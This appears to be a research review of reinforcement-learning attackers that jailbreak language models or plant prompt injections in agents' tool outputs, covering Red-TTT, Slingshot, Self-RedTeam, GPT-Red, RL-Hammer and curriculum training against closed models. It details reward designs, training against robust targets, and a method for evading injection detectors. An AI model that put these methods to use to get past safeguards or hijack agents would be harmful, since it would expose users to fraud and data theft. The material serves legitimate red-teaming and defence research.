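Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the styles a rule chooses to diagnose a target's weaknesses. But ε-greedy and UCB had the same most-used style for only one of four targets. On GPT-4o, ε-greedy chose slang for 45.8% of its attempts, while UCB chose it for 7.3% and used historical scenarios most often. An ε-greedy rule can settle on whichever style happens to work early, so its most-used style may depend more on luck than on the target's weaknesses.

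### Updating the weights during an attack

Red-Bandit cannot use an attack that none of its ten adapters would write. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with test-time training (TTT), which changes the attacker's weights during the attack. For each goal, the attacker writes 120 prompts in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, the software scores the target's replies and updates a LoRA adapter once. It discards the adapter when the attack on that goal ends.

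The reward includes partial scores because a whole round often fails. The main part is the probability that the attack succeeded, as estimated by the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The reward also includes the StrongREJECT score, which is given less weight when the prompt shares few words with the goal, to keep the attacker from switching to an easier request. Long replies that are not refusals earn a small bonus.

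GRPO makes every above-average prompt more likely, which suits an attacker that needs a high average score. An attack on a single goal needs only one success. Red-TTT therefore concentrates on the best prompts, with an advantage of

Aᵢ = exp( βrᵢ ) / Σ exp( βrⱼ ) − 1/n

for a prompt with reward rᵢ in a batch of n. Here β is not the weight of a KL penalty, which Red-TTT omits. It controls how strongly the update favours the top of the batch, and rises from 0.33 in the first round to 5 in the last. The table shows the effect on four made-up prompts.

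| Reward | GRPO | Red-TTT, first round | Red-TTT, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 | −0.91 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −1.04 | −0.06 | −0.25 |

By the last round, even the second-best prompt becomes less likely. Each batch also includes up to two winning prompts from earlier rounds, so that the attacker does not lose a good prompt because it failed to generate it again.

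Hu and colleagues compared Red-TTT with attackers that also made 120 attempts but kept their weights fixed. The table shows the results averaged over four targets: Llama-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Starting attacker | Fixed weights | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, only prompted | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| ReNeLLM, a set of rewriting steps and templates | 68.3% | 80.9% |
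| Jailbreak-R1, already trained by reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| Average | 55.9% | 72.4% |

Adaptation helped the trained attacker almost as much as the untrained one, so it seems to add to earlier training more than replace it. PAIR and TAP put the feedback in the prompt instead of the weights, showing the attacker its earlier attempts and their scores. With this 7-billion-parameter attacker, both did much worse than independent sampling. A stronger model might make better use of such feedback.

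The HarmBench classifier supplied most of the reward and also measured success, so Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash re-score the results for the prompted Qwen model. When Gemini followed the same instructions as the classifier, the average success rate fell from 57.3% to 34.5% for Red-TTT and from 38.1% to 25.3% for fixed weights. This reduced Red-TTT's lead from 19 points to 9. On gpt-oss-20b, Red-TTT's rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, which suggests that most of its apparent successes there were classifier errors. Red-TTT still beat the fixed-weight attacker on every target.

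The gain also depends on several design choices. On Llama-3-8B, the full method reached 66%, while fixed weights reached 49%. Replacing the advantage formula with GRPO's lowered the rate to 50%, and leaving out the earlier winners lowered it to 46%. Red-TTT improved on fixed weights in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, which suggests that it wasn't just tuned to one test, as methods this sensitive often are.

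The budget of 120 excludes the calls in which the target grades its own replies to produce the StrongREJECT score. These calls roughly double the total sent to the target. But the prompted attacker with fixed weights needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT on Llama-3-8B, so doubling its budget would not have closed the gap.

Some of what the attacker learns is to stop refusing the task. In one published run, it refused its instructions for several rounds and first succeeded in the eighth. The next three rounds produced two, two and three successes out of eight. What it learns about one target may also be of little use against other models. The prompts that Red-TTT developed against Llama-3-8B worked on gpt-oss-20b for 7.5% of goals, the same rate as prompts from an attacker with fixed weights.

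### What a conversation adds to the update

A multi-turn attacker can adapt without changing its weights, because it reads each reply before writing its next message. Training it requires a small extension of the policy gradient. If the attacker writes messages 1, 3 and 5 of a conversation and the target writes the others, the gradient is

∇J = E[ A × Σ ∇ log π(mₜ | g, m₁…mₜ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over the attacker's messages only and A is the advantage of the whole conversation. The target's messages affect what the attacker reads, but their probabilities do not depend on the attacker's weights, so the software masks them out of the update.

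This rule makes an opening message more likely if the conversation ends in success, even when the message achieves nothing by itself. The attacker can therefore learn to send messages that set up later ones, but a useless message in a successful conversation gets the same credit.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) used this rule to train Slingshot, a Qwen2.5-7B attacker that talks to an AI agent called the operator. The operator has tools and access to private data such as bank records. Slingshot has neither and tries to persuade the operator to misuse its tools or access. A program checks whether the operator made the forbidden tool call or disclosed the data, so measuring success doesn't require judging whether a reply is harmful.

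The training algorithm, CISPO, limits large updates by capping each token's weight. Unlike PPO, it still learns from tokens whose probability has moved too far, which helps with rare tokens that turn an attack in a new direction.

Slingshot earns 1 point for success and, because successes are rare at first, up to 1 more for a coherent strategy, as rated by a Qwen model. The software multiplies the total by 0.5 if the operator refused at any stage, by 0.4 if it ended the conversation, and by as little as 0.1 for gibberish.

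Training used 70 tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded 6 to 20% of the time, and took 156 hours of A100 processor time. On 41 new, harder tasks, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts against a 32-billion-weight Qwen operator, compared with 1.7% for the untrained attacker with instructions on strategy. Slingshot's ASR@10 was 80.4%, and the untrained attacker's was 15.0%. However, some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks, because Nellessen and Kachman made their 575 tasks by varying a smaller set of handwritten scenarios, for example by replacing a social security number with a passport number.

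Slingshot learned hardly any persuasion. It converged on short commands that read like instructions to a computer, and an attacker limited to one message did nearly as well as one with three (73.1% against 77.4% at their best during training). Nellessen and Kachman conclude that a single well-worded command is enough to get past the operator's safety training. The reward may have contributed to this result, because it gives the attacker little incentive to learn to overcome refusals. A conversation that overcomes a refusal and succeeds, with a strategy score of 0.6, receives (1 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.8. An attempt that fails without a refusal receives the same reward if its strategy scores 0.8.

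AdvGRPO, the training method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, scores every message separately. A message that draws a refusal scores close to zero, even if the next one succeeds. This makes it clearer which message worked but gives less credit to messages that prepare for a later success, so a second score rates how well the messages build on one another. On HarmBench, their 14-billion-weight attacker succeeded on 79.5% of goals with one message and 91.0% with up to five. The extra attempts alone could explain the higher rate, so the difference does not prove that the attacker benefits from reading the replies.

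### Training the target on the attacks

The simplest way to fix a target is to fine-tune it to refuse the prompts that worked. Paulus and colleagues had AdvPrompter write 2,000 prompts, paired them with refusals and trained Mistral-7B on the pairs. AdvPrompter's ASR@6 on the 104 validation goals fell from 93.3% to 1.9%. When they trained AdvPrompter again, against the fine-tuned model, it regained part of its success, so the 1.9% measured Mistral's resistance only to the earlier version of the attacker.

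Training a target on more varied attacks should protect it better. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned targets on prompts from their GFlowNet attacker, and the resulting models also resisted other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. But Active Attacks later broke a target trained on GFlowNet prompts.

If retraining the attacker reveals new failures, a developer can fix those too and repeat the cycle. Co-training combines these steps into a single process. It rewards the target, which these papers call the defender, for resisting the attacker's current attacks.

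### Taking turns: AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and the defender, updating one ten times while the other stayed fixed. The defender's reward for a harmful goal was 1 minus the attacker's score. A defender could maximise this by refusing everything, so the training data also included harmless requests, which the defender was rewarded for answering helpfully.

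Co-training is unstable when one side gets too far ahead. Deflecting a weak attack is much easier than inventing a good one, so a defender that starts against an untrained attacker soon wins nearly every time. The attacker then has few successes to learn from, and the defender learns little from winning. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker alone before they began training the defender.

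Another problem comes from adding several scores together. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts. The judge gives the target's replies 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 for harm, and gives the prompts 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 for how well they are written. With equal weights, the totals are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so GRPO gives the fourth prompt an advantage of −1.31, although it is the only one that made any progress. AdvGRPO uses a variant called GDPO, which standardises each kind of score within the group before adding them. The fourth prompt's advantage is then 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32, and it becomes more likely. (A final rescaling across the whole batch follows.)

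Bullwinkel and colleagues tested these remedies by removing one at a time, with three training runs for each version. The failure rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, was 21.8% for the full method, 30.4% without GDPO and 32.1% without the attacker's head start. Removing either remedy made results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 17 points, so three runs cannot establish the size of the effect. Switching sides after every update instead of every ten made almost no difference (22.9%).

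The attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and none of the remedies tried prevented this mode collapse. Two recent methods for keeping GRPO's outputs varied did not help much. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that these methods encourage variety in individual tokens, but the attacker lacked variety in its strategies.

### One model in both roles: Self-RedTeam

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender at the same time. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model writes an attack, replies to it, and learns from both roles in the same update. (This is a different Liu from the one behind Auto-RT.)

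A result from game theory motivates training a defender against an attacker that adapts. Suppose a judge scores each reply between −1 and 1, the defender tries to raise the score, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The defender's average score must then be at least 0, since it could always refuse. No prompt can score below that average, since the attacker would switch to it. The defender's reply to every possible prompt therefore scores at least 0, which means it is safe.

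The proof shows what such training would produce if it reached an equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that training a real language model reaches one. In the proof, "safe" means safe according to the judge. The real training also differs from the game in the proof because it adds other rewards and makes the attacker rewrite requests from a fixed list.

When the attacker and defender share weights, comparing their rewards to a common average can skew training. Suppose the attacker fails three times out of four, so its rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 1, and the defender's are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The common average is 0, so most attacks score below it and most replies above it, and the update mainly discourages attacking. Self-RedTeam instead calculates advantages separately for each role, which gives the one successful attack an advantage of 1.73, each failed attack −0.58, and the defender's one mistake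 −1.73. Liu and colleagues found this separation essential for a single model to learn both roles.

Half of the requests on the list are harmless, and the attacker rewrites them to look suspicious. The attacker wins if the defender refuses one of these, which discourages the defender from refusing everything. Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, the win rate of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in ordinary supervised fine-tuning restored it to 38.1% but lost some of the safety gain. The failure rate on WildJailbreak was 74.2% before training, 27.2% after training on the game alone, and 37.2% with fine-tuning mixed in.

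Liu and colleagues found that an attacker's prompts were more varied when the defender was trained alongside it through self-play. Against a fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, according to a GPT-4o classifier. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

To see what the live attacker contributed, Self-RedTeam was also compared with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, with the same supervised fine-tuning added. The fixed-attack defender failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. On DAN, a collection of "do anything now" jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online, their failure rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

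### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied self-play on a far larger scale, though all the results below are its own measurements of its own models. It trained GPT-Red together with a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and still completing its original task. Requiring the defender to complete its task serves the same purpose as the harmless requests in the academic experiments. Training against several defenders should also discourage attacks that exploit a quirk of only one.

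Each training scenario specifies which part of the material GPT-Red controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. The goals include fraudulent payments, theft of cloud passwords and keys, and turning off two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026).

OpenAI says that training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a pre-trained model into a product, but it gives no figure. It does report using the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is about 4,500 times the computation used to train Slingshot.

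The main test of GPT-Red as an attacker was the replica of a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The gap reflects more than skill, because a scenario counts as broken after a single success, which favors the side that can make more attempts, and GPT-Red often had access to the target's word probabilities.

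In a smaller test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. In another test, GPT-Red successfully attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini in more of the ten data-theft scenarios than a prompted GPT-5.5 did, and used fewer tokens.

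OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training each of its models since GPT-5.3. Once trained, GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6. The Sol version of that model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts in scenarios that were not part of training. OpenAI also reports that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it does not refuse legitimate requests more often.

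A rate of 0.05% is one failure in 2,000 attempts, but this is an average, and GPT-5.6 could still fail regularly in a few scenarios.

### Attackers the defender has not met

The 1.9% for Mistral-7B and the 0.05% for GPT-5.6 both measure resistance to the attacker whose prompts the model trained on, though with new goals or scenarios. Showing general robustness requires testing against attackers that had no part in the training.

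Liu and colleagues ran three such attacks on models before and after Self-RedTeam training. The AutoDAN they used is a search that repeatedly modifies and recombines prompts, and X-Teaming uses GPT-4o to plan an attack over several turns of conversation.

| Target | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
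| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every rate fell under judges other than the one used in training, so the models learned something general. But X-Teaming still broke all three models most of the time. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes single prompts, which may be why the defence helped less against an attack that unfolds over a conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several co-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on published collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models with preference optimisation, which trains them on comparisons between pairs of outputs. The first four columns show failure rates. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests from XSTest that sound harmful.

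| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

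AdvGRPO nearly eliminated failures on WildGuardTest, but about a quarter of the DAN prompts still worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker used too few framings to prepare the defender for DAN's very different style. A stronger attacker produced a somewhat stronger defender, but the larger model did not fix the weakness on DAN.

The results in the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame rows come from AdvGame's developers and conflict in places with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that Self-RedTeam raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 94.8% to 96.0%. The last column matters because a model can look robust by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. Liu and colleagues also tested an older defence, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from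 92.4% to 0.4%.

Training against one kind of attack may make another kind easier. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Slingshot succeeded against it in 39.2% of attempts, compared with 11.5% against the original Llama. The test put the defence at a disadvantage, because it relies on the developer marking untrusted text as data and Slingshot's messages arrived as ordinary conversation. But an untrained attacker with no instructions on strategy also succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign (20.0%) than against Llama (0.4%), so Slingshot's training does not explain the whole difference. The fine-tuning seems to have weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

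There is less published evidence on how GPT-5.6 handles other attacks. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. That is a real improvement, but smaller than the 0.05% suggests. OpenAI also reports results on "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on Sol. If the true figure is anywhere near 10%, Sol fails far more often on this known type of attack than on the finished GPT-Red's direct injections, perhaps because GPT-Red was using other attacks by the end of its training.

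A harder test would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as its target. Mistral-7B began to fail again when Paulus and colleagues resumed AdvPrompter's training against it.

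## How attackers trained on open weights perform against closed models

In *Climbing the Hill*, outside researchers Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight attacker against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two less robust members of the GPT-5.6 family, using only the replies that any paying customer can get. With ten attempts per case, the attacker got Terra, the more robust of the two, to carry out a planted instruction in 45% of cases.

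An open-weight attacker can be used against a closed model in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains against an open model, and its developer then tries the resulting prompts on the closed one. In direct training, the attacker trains against the closed model itself, and a judge scores that model's replies to ordinary queries. Transfer may take about a thousand queries to the closed model, all for the final test, while direct training can take a hundred thousand.

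### Transfer from open targets

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B and tried its prompts on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 104 AdvBench goals, AdvPrompter beat the universal GCG and AutoDAN suffixes against both models with one attempt per goal, and its lead grew with ten attempts (1,040 queries per model). The researchers attribute this to AdvPrompter fitting each suffix to the request and varying it between attempts.

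This result is mostly of historical interest because the judge matched keywords and the goals came from the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings. The most resistant target in the test was Llama-2, whose weights are open, so closed weights did little to make a model hard to attack.

Lee and colleagues report that many prompts from their GFlowNet attacker worked on models it had not trained against, while prompts from earlier reinforcement-learning attackers did not. The new targets they name are all open models, including larger versions of Llama-2, two sizes of Llama-3, and Mistral-7B. Ntais tested his attacker on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it succeeded less than half as often as on the open model it was trained against.

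In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained the same attacker, RL-Hammer, against different targets and tried each version on all of them, which makes it possible to compare transfer with direct training. RL-Hammer is Llama-3.1-8B with a LoRA adapter, trained by GRPO to write prompt injections. It receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and writes text that software inserts into the output of a tool that an AI agent uses. A program then checks whether the agent took the intended action with the right details. The goals come from InjecAgent, a public set of injection scenarios, with 310 for training and 100 for testing.

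The table shows success rates on the test goals. Each row is a version of the attacker, and each column is a closed model that it attacked.

| Attacker trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B (open) | 11% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 11% |
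| GPT-4o | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63% | 29% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

Attackers trained on open models mostly failed against closed ones. The attacker trained on ordinary Llama succeeded against only one of the six closed models. Training on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama that resists prompt injection, worked better, but the resulting attacker still never succeeded against GPT-5. It succeeded on 99% of goals against the 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, so its prompts transferred well within one family of models.

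Direct training worked on 72 to 98% of the goals. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reaches at least 80% on every target, but their results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are lower. Because they tested only 100 goals, the true rate for GPT-5 could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%.

### How RL-Hammer gets its first successes

Ordinary GRPO reached about 60% attack success against Llama-3.1-8B but almost none against commercial or defended models, because nearly all the attacker's prompts failed during training. Wen and colleagues therefore sent each prompt to two targets, the robust model they wanted to break and the much easier Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt earns a reward of 1 if it breaks both, α if it breaks only the robust target, 1 − α if it breaks only the easy one, and 0 if it breaks neither.

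Suppose α is 0.5 and the attacker writes four prompts. One breaks both targets, one breaks only Llama, and two break neither. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The attacker learns most from the prompt that broke the robust target, but it would have learned something from the group even without that prompt.

Training on Llama first and then switching to the robust model did not work, because by then the attacker had settled on prompts that worked only on Llama. Wen and colleagues noticed that prompts that worked on both models sometimes appeared midway through training on Llama. Joint training on both models gives such prompts a higher reward as soon as they appear.

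They also removed the KL penalty, which had slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. The attacker still wrote readable text, probably because it started from a model that already wrote fluently.

Training sends 99,200 prompts to the closed target, with eight prompts for each of 310 goals on each of 40 passes through the data. *AutoDojo*, a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, reports that the settings Wen and colleagues released use 20 passes with 32 prompts per goal, which would double the total for the same 310 goals.

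The trained attacker often puts the same wording around every goal. Wen and colleagues point out that anyone could then reuse the wording without the attacker. This makes the attack easy to repeat, but the shared wording also means that the 98% for GPT-4o may come from a single weakness, which OpenAI could fix after seeing a few examples.

### Stepping stones to GPT-5.6

When Yin and colleagues used RL-Hammer's joint training against two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, its success rate was zero on both. They made ten attempts at each of the 560 injection cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. RL-Hammer is still used to test defences. For example, *Heads of Security* (2026) also trained an RL-Hammer attacker against Luna, with the open GPT-OSS-20B as the easy target.

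A more recent method, *PISmith* (2026), also scored zero on both GPT-5.6 models. It gives the attacker a bonus for varied output and, when successes are rare, increases both that bonus and the size of the update from each success. These changes helped on GPT-5-nano, an easier closed model, where Yin and colleagues cite success rates of 95% for PISmith, 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for ordinary GRPO. But PISmith has no success to amplify when every prompt in a group fails.

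Yin and colleagues solved this by training one attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, an approach called curriculum learning. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, which has half as many weights as RL-Hammer's Llama, and they trained it with PISmith at every stage. The reward was 1 if the agent carried out the planted instruction and 0 otherwise.

| Training targets, in order | Success on Luna, ASR@1 / ASR@10 | Success on Terra, ASR@1 / ASR@10 |
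|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4 / 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3 / 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 0.9 / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6 / 93.8% | 18.3 / 45.0% |

All the training targets here are closed models, so this is direct training throughout. The only open weights are the attacker's.

The order of the target models matters because the attacker needs at least a few successes at the start of each stage. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra (ten on each of 180 training cases). After further training on Luna, it succeeded in about 34 attempts (1.9%), spread over 11 cases. Those successes were enough for training on Terra to raise its ASR@10 across all 180 cases from 6.1% to 58.3%.

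GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target because the attacker learned to contradict the user's instructions openly, which works on a weak model but is what robust models are trained to reject. The attacker had to find a less confrontational approach against GPT-5-nano, and the later stages refined it. An easier target is therefore useful only if attacks that work on it might also work on the next target.

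The 45% for Terra includes the 180 GitHub cases that the attacker trained on. On the other 380 cases, the attacker's ASR@10 works out to about 39%. On a different benchmark, AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded against Terra within ten attempts on 29.9% of cases, ranging from 17.7% in office tasks to 91.4% in tasks that use the messaging service Slack. Giving Terra more time to reason reduced its failure rate on AgentDyn only slightly, from 48.4% at the lowest of three settings to 43.6% at the highest.

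### Trying the attacker on other closed models

After the Terra stage, Yin and colleagues tried the attacker on closed models it had not trained against. This is also transfer, but from one closed model to another. The last two columns separate the GitHub cases, which the attacker had trained on, from the rest.

| Target | ASR@1, all cases | ASR@10, all cases | ASR@10, GitHub | ASR@10, other cases |
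|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80% | 32% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2% | 35.5% | 47% | 31% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 6.7% | 22.0% | 31% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 26% | 20% |

With the same number of attempts against the last four models, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded in one of 560 cases against Muse Spark 1.2 and in none against the other three. The trained attacker's results are much better than RL-Hammer's transfer from open targets to GPT-5, although the benchmarks differ. A robust closed model seems to be a good training target for attacks on other closed models, much as Meta-SecAlign was a better stand-in than ordinary Llama.

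Sol is the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models. Without any training on Sol, the small attacker's prompts worked against it 2.9% of the time, nearly 60 times the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct injections. The scenarios differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it supports the suspicion that Sol resists GPT-Red, the attacker it trained against, better than it resists others. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol. They note that the attacker's starting rate on Terra was even lower than its rate on Sol, so further training might well raise the rate on Sol.

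Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without any additional training, the same attacker reached 73.9% against the next version, 1.3, which Meta says resists prompt injection better.

An attacker's success rate only sometimes carries over to a model's successor. RL-Hammer's success rate was 98% on GPT-4o but 1% on GPT-5, and the success rate of the attacker trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 36% on Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the success carried over between the Muse Spark models, possibly because they are consecutive releases. Even when a new version blocks most of an attacker's prompts, the few that still work give its developer a starting point for the next round of training.

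### Less is known about jailbreaks

Prompt injection and jailbreaking test different defences, so the Terra result does not show that a small attacker could get dangerous information out of Terra. In one AgentDyn case, the planted instruction is to post a comment praising someone's work. The comment itself is harmless, so the agent only has to detect that the user never asked for it, whereas the target of a jailbreak has to detect that the request is harmful.

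The clearest result for jailbreaks by direct training is still Bullwinkel and colleagues' 90% success rate against GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Red-TTT's targets included one 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Red-TTT's average success rate depends heavily on which judge is used.

Li and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained models to find prompts that cause jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unwanted behaviour (*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, 2025). They report a 100% success rate on part of AdvBench and 85% for hallucinations. The perfect score confirms that trained attackers can master this kind of goal, but it can't show whether another method is better, and it gives little idea of how the same attacker would do against a better-defended model.

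### Whether a stronger model could do it without training

The untrained attackers in these experiments are small, so a much more capable model might succeed with instructions alone. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using jailbreak methods that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, also tended to succeed more often, so persuasion or an understanding of people may be important in these attacks.

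The untrained Qwen3-4B fits this trend, because it almost never succeeded against models far more capable than itself. After training, it broke them regularly without becoming more capable in general. The two studies cover different kinds of attack, but low general ability is not enough to show that a trained attacker is harmless. Training can also produce methods that a human red-teamer would be unlikely to use. Slingshot, for example, learned to use short commands instead of persuasion.

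*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tests whether reasoning models can jailbreak other models with instructions alone. The researchers told four reasoning models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, to jailbreak nine widely used models over several turns of conversation. They conclude that these attackers have made jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. If so, someone who wants an ordinary jailbreak may not need to train an attacker.

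A fair comparison would give the trained and untrained attackers the same number of queries, including those used in training, but most published comparisons count only the attempts made during the test. The untrained Qwen3-4B made 5,600 attempts on GPT-6-Luna without success, so its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05%. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce around 50 successes. An untrained attacker given as many queries as the trained one used in training might therefore find a few attacks, though far fewer than the trained one.

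Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RL-Hammer's Llama attacker succeeded 3% of the time before training and 83% after. If every goal were equally hard, the untrained model would need about 33 attempts per success and the trained one about 1.2. Training would then save roughly 32 queries per goal, so it would take some 3,100 goals to save as many queries as the 99,200 used in training. In practice, the untrained model probably can't achieve some goals however often it tries, which makes training worthwhile much sooner. Training is the better choice for a developer who needs thousands of attacks, but it wastes queries for someone with one goal and a target that a prompted model breaks 3% of the time.

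Two comparisons control the budget, with conflicting results. Red-TTT did better than attackers that kept their weights fixed and made the same number of attempts. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares its attack generator with RL-Hammer and PISmith on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. It first limited all three to the same number of trial attacks, then let the two trained attackers use their full published schedules. PISmith's schedule used 16 prompts for each of 280 task combinations over ten passes, or 44,800 in total. With the larger budgets, both trained attackers improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a large margin, but AutoDojo's attack remained the strongest against eight defences.

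GPT-4o-mini is an easy target by current standards, and training should help most where ordinary attempts almost never work. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5 supports this, but GPT-Red had far more compute than any outsider's attacker. To settle the question, researchers could give a prompted frontier model the whole query budget of Yin and colleagues' curriculum, let it learn from its failures in context, and set it against Terra.

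### From a benchmark to a product

The newest success rates come from tests of models in simulated environments, but a company's product usually has other defences around the model. In their survey, Xu and colleagues distinguish defences inside the model, such as safety training, from filters that check the prompt before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user. A provider can replace a filter without retraining the model, so a published attack may stop working even though the model's name stays the same.

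Wen and colleagues also tested RL-Hammer against four detectors of injected text. Its prompts got past three of them without training to avoid detection. When the reward included avoiding detection, they got past all four with little loss of effectiveness. That training depended on seeing each detector's verdict on every prompt, so an outsider would find it harder to train against a private detector whose verdicts the provider does not reveal.

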